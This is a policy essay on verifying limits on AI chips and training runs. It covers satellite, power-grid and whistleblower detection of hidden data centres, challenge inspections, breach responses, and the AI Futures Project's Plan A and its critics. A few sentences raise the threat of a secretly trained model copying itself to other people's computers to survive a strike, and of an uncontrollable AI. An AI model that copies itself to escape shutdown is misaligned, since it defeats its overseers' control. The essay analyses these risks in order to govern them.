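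Those owners were not hiding their buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a state has deliberately concealed, although they regard 100,000 as difficult to hide. They add that concealment has been little studied and that the range is very uncertain. One undiscovered site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal a tenth of State B's declared stock.

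### Electricity records

Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect electricity records to help much with small sites. A steady load of 1 megawatt could come from a cold store or a telephone exchange, and a load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a medium-sized business.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it considers the pattern of power use as well as the amount. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less at night. Among 796 metered buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90 per cent of their peak. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 such buildings in a national model, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. In the model itself, only about eight buildings have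 loads that steady.

Utilities already look for hidden electricity users. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and looked for illegal users where the two didn't match. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip site. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

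Inspectors would need random visits to find sites that do not stand out in the electricity data. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could each hold 16 H100s without standing out. A secret project that needed about 130 of these sites to do 10^26 FLOP in two years would be fairly easy to catch, since fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the American workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A project of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. At the Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, there might be only one or two sites, and inspectors would have to visit most of the 235,000.

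Parshall's method assumes that the measurements are honest and that the site uses the public grid. It suits a government looking for a company that is breaking the law, but it is much weaker when the government itself is cheating, because that government controls the utility that supplies the records. Foreign inspectors could install their own meters, but the United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighbourhoods. A rival with live readings from all of them would know a great deal about how to attack the grid.

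### Purchases, permits and intelligence

Data centres need transformers, chillers and backup generators as well as chips. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the public statements and private documents of the companies that supply them. If the suppliers are abroad, investigators may not need the suspected state's help. Local building permits are less useful when the suspected government issues them itself.

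Such records are very good for measuring known data centres. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips to estimate that one Nebraska data centre has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Finding sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news reports, rumours or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing. This warning applies even to the United States, where companies publish a good deal and have no treaty to evade.

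Intelligence agencies can get information that researchers can't. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that they start with the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, and use financial records to detect chip rentals and hiring. Sensors near a suspected site can also pick up vibrations from its cooling machinery, even if it is underground, though Koopmanschap and Barten classify this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

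Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party promises not to interfere with the others' "national technical means" (the treaty term for satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing) and not to use deliberate concealment against them. The promise not to conceal makes hiding a data centre a violation even if nobody can show what the chips inside were doing. Scher and colleagues think determined agencies would most likely notice a project with many researchers and chips, but they are less confident about a small team with ordinary hardware.

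Agencies also make mistakes. In 2002, American and British intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. A government accused on secret evidence will cite that mistake.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can report a site of any size. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and a fifth of the cases were in intelligence, so secrecy does not always stop people from reporting. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, and four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats.

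The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many employees saw something and said nothing. All the cases are fairly famous and most are American, and an engineer at a secret Chinese military laboratory would risk far more than most of these people did. Reports can also come late. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, more than half of a chip's working life.

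Beri and Baker recommend protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, letting them report anonymously and paying them a share of the resulting fine, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that American financial regulators pay. Funding rewards from fines would work when a company broke domestic law, but a state that broke a treaty might pay no fine, so the parties would need a separate fund.

The Scher draft would void any contract term that forbids such reports, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation as a violation of the treaty. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option but warn that it might look like paying citizens to defect. The Chinese and US governments would probably both see payments to their own citizens that way. Asylum helps only those who can leave the country, and a government can stop the staff of a secret project from travelling.

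### Which methods need consent

| Method | Does it need the suspected state's consent? | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes, to enter its airspace | At about the same size, since they also see only the outside |
| Electricity records | Yes, from its utilities | At 1,000 or fewer by Koopmanschap and Barten's account; Parshall finds 16 if the data are honest |
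| Purchases and permits | Not for foreign suppliers' records | When a site is small or its suppliers are domestic |
| Intelligence | No | Not publicly known |
| Whistleblowers | No, but protection at home depends on it | When few people know and all are loyal or afraid |
| Inspections | Yes | When inspectors don't know where to look |

The methods that need no consent work best on large sites. Finding small sites mostly requires the suspected state's cooperation or an informant. A treaty with a low threshold would therefore depend much more on access than one with a high threshold, and a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to negotiate for less access.

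### How much could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use the number of chips that can't be traced to an owner, about a million of the world's 20.2 million, as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that large would need every untraced chip in the world.

The bound has risen since Epoch collected those figures at the end of 2025. If the world's stock is now about 50 million H100-equivalents and 5 per cent of it is still untraced, the bound is about 2.5 million, more than twice State B's declared stock.

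It also assumes that inspectors can find a chip once they know who owns it. They could ask a private company to show them the chips it had bought, and its government could punish it for refusing. But if a government and a company cheated together, the company could declare fewer chips than it had, and inspectors could contradict it only with outside sales records. Such records exist for Nvidia's chips in China but not for Huawei's. So the bound is more useful against a rogue company than against a state with its own chip industry.

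Good tracking of new chips reduces the number of hidden chips over time, because nobody can add to a hidden stock and the chips already in it wear out. If chips last five years and a hidden stock of one million has equal numbers of each age, 400,000 would remain after three years and none after five.

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the 400,000 chips left after three years could do what 10.8 million can do today. The hidden stock would become more dangerous for about four years before it disappeared. Restrictions on research would slow algorithmic progress, so the parties have more reason to accept them if they doubt they can find all the hidden chips at the start.

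### The search for secret nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a complex they had been visiting for years.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary inspection arrangements. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment and all the buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors also get "complementary access" to look for undeclared material and activities. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting. They may interview operators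 and take environmental samples.

An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which can analyse single particles of uranium. The mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the element) shows whether the uranium has been enriched and by how much. Iran substantially renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples there in 2003, but they still found enriched uranium, which contradicted Iran's declarations. Iran had to explain the particles and attributed them to contaminated parts from abroad.

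Data centres leave no such trace. They produce heat and files, so once the chips are gone, wiping the floor for a sample won't show that they were there. Inspectors therefore have to find a data centre while the chips are in place, or reconstruct its history from bills, delivery records and witnesses. An archive of satellite images is probably the nearest substitute for a sample, because analysts who receive a tip can check when a building acquired its cooling equipment. But the archive won't help with a site too small to look unusual.

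Another IAEA practice, having inspectors compare a nuclear plant's plans with the actual building, is easier to copy. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at declared data centres to check for hidden rooms. States could agree to this before construction, when the plans are easy to check.

### Challenge inspections

A party that suspects a particular building needs to be able to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest formal rule for this. Any member may demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three quarters of its members.

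No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by June 2026, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching air strikes.

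Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, but inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) doubted for years that the declaration was complete. They got much better access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) describes a visit in January 2026 to undeclared items at a military base. In May, a team backed by the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

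The IAEA can ask for a "special inspection", but it has rarely done so. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, partly because of intelligence from member states, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

States have several reasons not to demand an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and it will look foolish if the building is empty. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. The right to demand inspections may still have deterred some cheating without being used, but nobody can measure that.

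The Scher draft adopts the convention's challenge inspections but weakens them. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the two-member governing council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The state has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials from another party may search people and vehicles that leave. That search matters more for chips than for chemicals, because inspectors who arrive after the chips have gone will probably find nothing.

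*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests letting an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches. The host country would then be unable to veto individual inspections, though it could still reject any judge it thought too independent.

Negotiators could also make the visits routine. New START's inspectors could make 18 visits a year without alleging a violation, so a visit was not an insult. If the United States and China each used all 20 inspections that the Scher draft allows in a country each year, an inspector's arrival would reveal little about what the other side knew. But 20 visits are far too few for a random search, which could take thousands on Parshall's figures. They would be useful mainly when satellites, records or an informant had already narrowed the search to a few buildings.

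## Judging compliance and responding to a breach

Inspectors can never prove that a state is hiding nothing. If they search for years and find no secret data centre, there may be none, or they may have looked in the wrong places. Governments therefore have to decide before signing an agreement how much doubt they can accept and how they will respond to evidence of cheating.

### Three inspections or seven

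The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had told the Soviets that two to four would be enough. He also suspected the inspectors would be spies.

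Suppose that instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and that ten of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three at random would have a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits would raise that to 53 per cent. Whether 27 per cent would be enough depended on how much the Soviet leaders feared exposure and how much ten small tests would help them, and seismologists could not determine either. As Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

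The talks on a complete ban failed after the Americans refused to risk a few undetected Soviet tests. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that August still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers went on to legally explode hundreds of bombs underground.

Daley thinks AI could produce a worse version of this quarrel. Measures to protect secrets from inspectors restore some of the doubt that inspections are meant to remove. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also helps them work out information they were not meant to have. Opponents at home can point to the remaining doubt and demand more monitoring. If Daley is right, better monitoring technology will not necessarily make a treaty easier to agree on.

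### Adequate and effective verification

When the Carter administration defended the SALT II treaty in 1979, it asked the Senate to accept "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States could detect, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to threaten its security. Ronald Reagan's officials thought this standard had been too lenient and demanded "effective" verification. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze explained in 1988 that the United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the Soviets any benefit from it. The two standards differ less than the argument over them suggested, since both tolerate small violations and depend on a timely response.

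Military significance is harder to define for chips. If State B, with 1 million declared chips, hid another 200,000, State A's advantage would fall from 10:1 to 8.3:1, which would hardly change the balance between them. But those 200,000 chips could do 10^27 FLOP of training in about 145 days, and two of the four drafts ban larger runs as a danger to everyone. A government has to know whether it fears a shift in the balance or a dangerous training run before it can decide whether a violation matters.

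### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA has set numerical standards for this kind of judgement. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb.

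Negotiators could define a significant quantity of chips in the same way, as the number that could finish a forbidden training run before the other side could detect it and respond. Rearranging the formula for training time gives

chips = FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × time available)

If detection and response together take 90 days, and the chips are H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a significant quantity is about 320,000 chips for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, 32,000 for 10^26, and 320 for the Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24. Cutting the 90 days to 30 would let the parties tolerate three times as many hidden chips.

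The nuclear figures have stayed the same for decades, although critics say a skilled designer needs much less plutonium. The chip figure would keep falling as a given capability came to need less computing. If that need drops by two-thirds each year, a significant quantity of 320,000 chips would fall to about 36,000 after two years and 4,000 after four. The four-year figure is below the roughly 10,000 chips at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing sites.

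A percentage standard would create another dispute. At a large plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A 1 per cent error in counting chips would be 10,000 chips for State B but 100,000 for State A, so B could reasonably demand a more accurate count of A's chips than it allowed for its own.

### Breakout and the inspectors' calendar

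The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would need to reach each of four training totals at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

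Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult but not impossible to hide. If the parties update their registers every 90 days, such a cluster could start a run of 10^26 FLOP the day after one update and finish two months before the next. Inspections every six months would leave an even longer gap.

For the other side to stop a run, it needs

time to finish the run > time to detect + time to judge + time to respond

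Suppose an informant reports the site on day 20. Under the Scher draft, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and the accused government then has five days to explain itself, which takes the process to day 26. A run of 10^26 FLOP ends on day 29, so the rival has three days to decide on a response and carry it out.

A run of 10^27 FLOP leaves much more time to discover the site and respond. If intelligence agencies have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the site in any 29-day period, they have a 10 per cent chance of catching the shorter run before it ends and a 65 per cent chance of catching the longer one. If the rival needs 90 days to respond after discovering the site, it has about a 52 per cent chance of stopping the longer run.

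Discovering a breach late can still help, because a secretly trained model, unlike a secretly built bomb, needs chips to run. If the response takes away most of the state's chips, the model can do less harm in a cyber campaign or in the hands of military staff. Taking chips away may not help against a model that can copy itself to other people's computers, which is one of the things supporters of low ceilings fear.

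### How sure a government has to be

Evidence of a breach will usually be ambiguous. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that its monitoring raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where there is cheating and 5 per cent of cases where there is not. After one alarm the chance of cheating is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 46 per cent

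An alarm from even a fairly good system would be wrong slightly more often than right. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance of a real breach to 93 per cent, but only if the two alarms did not have the same innocent cause, such as a badly labelled shipment.

How much proof to demand depends on the response. A government that wants to minimise the expected harm should act when

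chance of a breach > harm from acting wrongly ÷ (harm from acting wrongly + harm from ignoring a real breach)

If wrongly suspending chip deliveries does a tenth as much harm as ignoring a real breach, a 9 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify suspension. If wrongly bombing a data centre does ten times as much harm as ignoring a real breach, the government should wait until it is 91 per cent sure. The single alarm would justify a suspension but not a strike. Nobody could estimate these harms this precisely in a crisis, but the parties could agree in advance that milder responses need less proof.

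### Who would judge

The superpowers usually judged each other's compliance in private, through joint commissions with no power to decide anything. The Standing Consultative Commission, which they created in 1972, settled a number of ambiguities this way, but it was much less effective at resolving a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow called it a space-tracking station and did not admit the violation for six years, which is longer than most AI chips last. The Scher draft's two-member council would have the same weakness, since the accused state would sit on it and hold a veto.

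An international agency can find a state in breach even if that state rejects the finding. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a body modelled on the IAEA that would also receive intelligence from states. Other countries might believe such a body more readily than the United States or China. But a board of 35 governments decides the IAEA's verdicts, and they weigh their interests as well as the evidence. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006. The United States or China could veto any measure the Council proposed against it.

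A treaty could also leave the judging to national regulators who check each other's work. These regulators already have legal power over their own companies, so states wouldn't have to create a world authority. This works well when a company has cheated and its government wants to know. But if the government itself is cheating, the foreign regulator can do little more than report this to its own government, and the matter becomes a dispute between the two governments.

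Daley's version is a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare reports of chip use with the registers and request access when they did not match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. That seems the best of these arrangements for two rivals, because the secretariat could establish facts without having to rule that a great power had broken the treaty. It would still need a way round the veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had one. If a participant complained of a breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. A chip treaty could copy it by making permission to buy new chips lapse unless both sides renewed it. But 30 days is also about enough time for the hidden cluster of 100,000 chips to perform 10^26 FLOP.

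### What follows detection

In a 1961 article, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat will consider how the others would respond, as well as whether they would notice. The others may do very little, because to respond they must admit that their policy has failed, persuade a doubtful public and accept new costs. Britain, for example, knew by 1935 that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but that June it signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of the British fleet.

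Consultation is the natural first step because many alarms have innocent causes. But it also gives a cheating state time and may reveal how the accuser learned of a suspected site. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The two countries discussed the accusation in the treaty's commission, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

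The other side could suspend chip supplies at once, but the effect would be slow. If State B imported all its chips and they lasted five years, a month's embargo would shrink its stock by less than 2 per cent, which would not interrupt a 29-day run. A longer embargo would do more harm, though not to a state that makes its own chips. Broader sanctions would also act slowly. They hurt the country that imposes them too, and China has shown with its controls on rare-earth exports that it can retaliate.

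Matching growth means that one side's breach frees the others from their limits. The naval powers wrote such a clause into their 1936 treaty. When Japan refused in 1938 to say whether it was building oversized battleships, the United States, Britain and France raised their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. State A could respond more quickly if it kept a reserve of chips under seal for use after a breach. Matching growth restores the balance of power, which is enough if the parties mainly fear each other. But if they signed because training beyond the ceiling might produce an AI that nobody can control, a second training run above the ceiling adds to the danger.

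Chips with a working lock can be shut down remotely within minutes. But a state that hides chips will have made sure that they do not depend on a rival's signal. The other side could therefore shut down only the declared chips, which would harm the cheating state's hospitals and banks but leave the secret project running. The threat of shutdown could still deter a government that values its economy more than the project.

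The remaining option is force, from computer sabotage to air strikes. Some strategists expect the threat of sabotage to restrain a race even without a treaty, because an AI project is easier to disrupt than to protect. Scher includes the destruction of infrastructure among the possible penalties, and the Scher draft permits strikes as a last resort. A strike between two nuclear powers could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent, and it could also end the inspections. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran restricted inspectors' access, and months later the agency could not say where Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was.

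None of these responses would reliably stop a one-month run that had already begun. A treaty therefore has to either deter such a run, through a large penalty that the other side is willing to impose, or keep hidden stocks too small for any quick run.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to combine those two approaches. It is a year-by-year scenario with technical supplements, and the group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a deal, "Plan A", that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the advice as slowing everything down. That is a fair description of what happens to AI research, but AI keeps spreading through the scenario's economy, which at times almost doubles in a year.

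Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the plan, describes the deal in three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Second, they locate existing chips using customer records and the visible size of data centres, and expect to trace 98.5 per cent. Third, they move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Training continues under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. It pauses in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and those AIs help to solve the safety problems during the pause.

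Each country continues to regulate its own companies. Companies must publish how they train their models, so that foreign governments and outside researchers can look for dangerous methods, but customers' conversations stay private. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, say the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. On 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, that is $3 million to $30 million. The leading AI companies would lose more than this because they would give up their trade secrets, and the group accepts that its policies would cut their profits dramatically.

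Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, describes the penalty for cheating, "mutually assured compute destruction". American chips would stop unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its rival's homeland. Each country would keep as much hardware as it held before the deal in storage, out of its rival's reach.

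This arrangement partly addresses the problem Fearon described, in which a state refuses a bargain because it would strengthen its rival. The United States could let China catch up without making the concession permanent. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing and China 20 per cent, a ratio of less than 2:1. If the deal collapsed and both sides carried out the threat, only the stored chips would remain, and the ratio would go back to 10:1.

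### The covert programme in Plan A

The group tested its plan against a government that signs the deal but cheats as hard as it can. In the scenario, China hides a project beneath a hydroelectric dam. Under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the plan's estimate of how much computing such a project could have. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently, China could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would fall within that range only if the world had more than 100 million by then, at least twice today's stock.

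At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in 19 days, so this remainder would be a disaster by the standards of any of the four earlier drafts. The group accepts it in Plan A because their test is whether the secret project could overtake the open ones. The open projects would start with more than 60 times as much computing power and keep growing, while the secret project could add almost nothing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan aims to finish by about 2040.

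This is in effect the old "adequate" standard, under which the only test is whether cheating would change the outcome in time to matter. It suits a government worried about falling behind. It is less reassuring if a hidden project could build an uncontrollable AI while far behind the leaders. Publishing research makes that easier, because the hidden project can read it. A co-author of the plan replied that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not. The plan therefore holds back progress in algorithms and lets the open projects advance mainly by adding chips. The co-author also noted that the figure of 1.5 million leaves out the chance that the hidden project is discovered.

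A reader on the AI Futures Project site objected that China would gain by signing and cheating, whatever happened to its secret project, because the deal would slow the Americans down. The deal would slow China's open projects too, but a government that expected to lose the race might still welcome a slowdown on both sides. Whether it would then risk cheating depends on the penalty.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

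Davidson agrees that AI progress will need to slow down at some point, but he thinks the penalty may fail and that Plan A makes failure much more dangerous. The plan holds back algorithms while the world's computing grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calls the new chips "dry tinder". The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing would make a runaway period of AI-driven research about five times faster. A period that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

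At that speed, a few days' delay in detecting a breach or destroying the chips could be fatal. The cheat could also copy its new model to safety before the strike. Davidson worries most, though, that the injured side would choose not to act. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here protect the cheat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, and its computing power relative to the United States would fall from more than half to a tenth. To stop the Americans from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots and lose its own, which by then would make up most of both economies.

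Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before any official had reviewed it. His other suggestion, to freeze the number of chips at first and let algorithms improve slowly, looks better. The parties could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to scrap chips they had already built. However, better algorithms leak to secret projects, so this version needs stricter limits on hidden chips.

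Other critics object to the weapon itself. Each country would give its main rival a way to cripple its economy, and the rival could use it, or threaten to, in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. The country whose economy depended less on AI might even gain from using it. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts could disagree for weeks about whether a training run broke the rules. The plan has no procedure for settling such disagreements before one country uses the weapon.

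The group has replied that it debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thinks that even loose bargaining under full transparency improves on the current race. In the interview, Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. Such contact would help with misunderstandings but seems less likely to work when one side thinks the other is lying. The wartime allies also had a common enemy whose armies they could see.

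### Trust and the capacity to govern

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring cannot replace trust, because the parties would still have to trust the opening declarations, the monitoring devices, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. The estimate of the covert programme supports this, since it depends on what the United States would accept as "unambiguous" evidence. A president could call almost any evidence ambiguous to keep the deal, or unambiguous to leave it.

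Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. The United States would have to direct private companies with a speed and authority it does not have, while Congress, the courts and the states all influenced the decisions. China can direct companies but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Canada and Mongolia may not want to host another country's most valuable targets. Data centres placed where an enemy can destroy them might also tempt a nervous government to strike first.

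Another problem is that the monitoring equipment is not ready. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years, which looks optimistic beside the five years that Harack and colleagues allowed. According to Friedman, the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

The AI Futures Project answers another critic, who thinks the plan gives states too much power, in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. The group points out that the American government can already see into data centres and coerce AI companies if it wants to. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see into data centres too, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research, on published evidence. This is a fair reply on secrecy, but it does not show that a ministry could process the evidence or act on it in a few days. In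 *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes a more practical defence from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks a partial or badly executed version would still be useful and could improve with time.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the team that wrote Plan A gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Friedman cites the team's estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. That is a high risk when, on Davidson's figures, a collapse would start a much faster race than the one the deal had stopped.

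Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can take back, and outside help in settling disputes. An early agreement might cover only notice of large training runs and visits to a few civilian sites. It would not stop a determined cheat, but it would show how each government reacts to an ambiguous report while a mistake would still do little harm. However, a slow series of small agreements could delay the full deal until deep into a runaway period of AI-driven research. One of the plan's authors argues under *Additional research for Plan A* that secret projects become much more worrying if the full deal starts that late.

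## Smaller and excluded states: their objections and possible answers

Plan A is a bargain between the United States and China, but it would put their most valuable targets in Mongolia and Canada. A limit on AI hardware would affect about 190 other states, because they buy chips, host data centres, supply chipmakers or have territory where someone could hide a forbidden project. Most of them own very little AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's figures for deliveries since 2022, about 18 per cent of AI computing power went to countries other than the United States and China.

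### What these governments object to

A ceiling set near present holdings would make the current inequality between states permanent. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Later that month the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the reasoning behind such remarks: if AI is becoming the main source of economic and military power, a rule that keeps the best of it for the United States and a few allies divides the world into two tiers. A freeze on hardware would be harsher than the naval ratios that France, Italy and Japan resented, because a country with no AI chips would get a quota of zero.

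Governments also fear losing the civil benefits of AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also meant giving everyone access to it, especially in the global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. In Kigali two months later, 49 African countries endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Under a ceiling, the United States could still move chips from advertising to medicine, but Malawi could not do the same if the ceiling took effect before it had any chips.

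The strength of this objection depends on what the treaty limits. Under a cap on training runs, a health ministry could still download an existing open-weight model and run it on a single eight-chip server. A cap on the total stock of chips would make computing scarcer and more expensive, and the poorest users would be priced out first.

Buyers also worry that suppliers could cut them off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) suggests that India's plan to develop its own AI processors by 2029 could be a response to American attempts to control the technology. A treaty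 that put remote locks in chips would give India another reason to make its own.

Brazil has objected for years that inspection burdens weaker states most. It has not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and it said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would take on no further nuclear restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. The same rule can also affect large and small states differently. The Scher draft allows 20 inspections of suspected sites in each country a year. If the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents, that would allow one inspection for every 500,000, while a country with 50,000 could face one for every 2,500. The smaller country would also have no spy satellites to check the larger one.

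Enforcement is also a burden. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained about the American export rules of November 2026. The United States expected Malaysian officials to stop illegal re-exports, but the officials had no proper records of who was buying the chips, so he asked the United States for the buyers' names.

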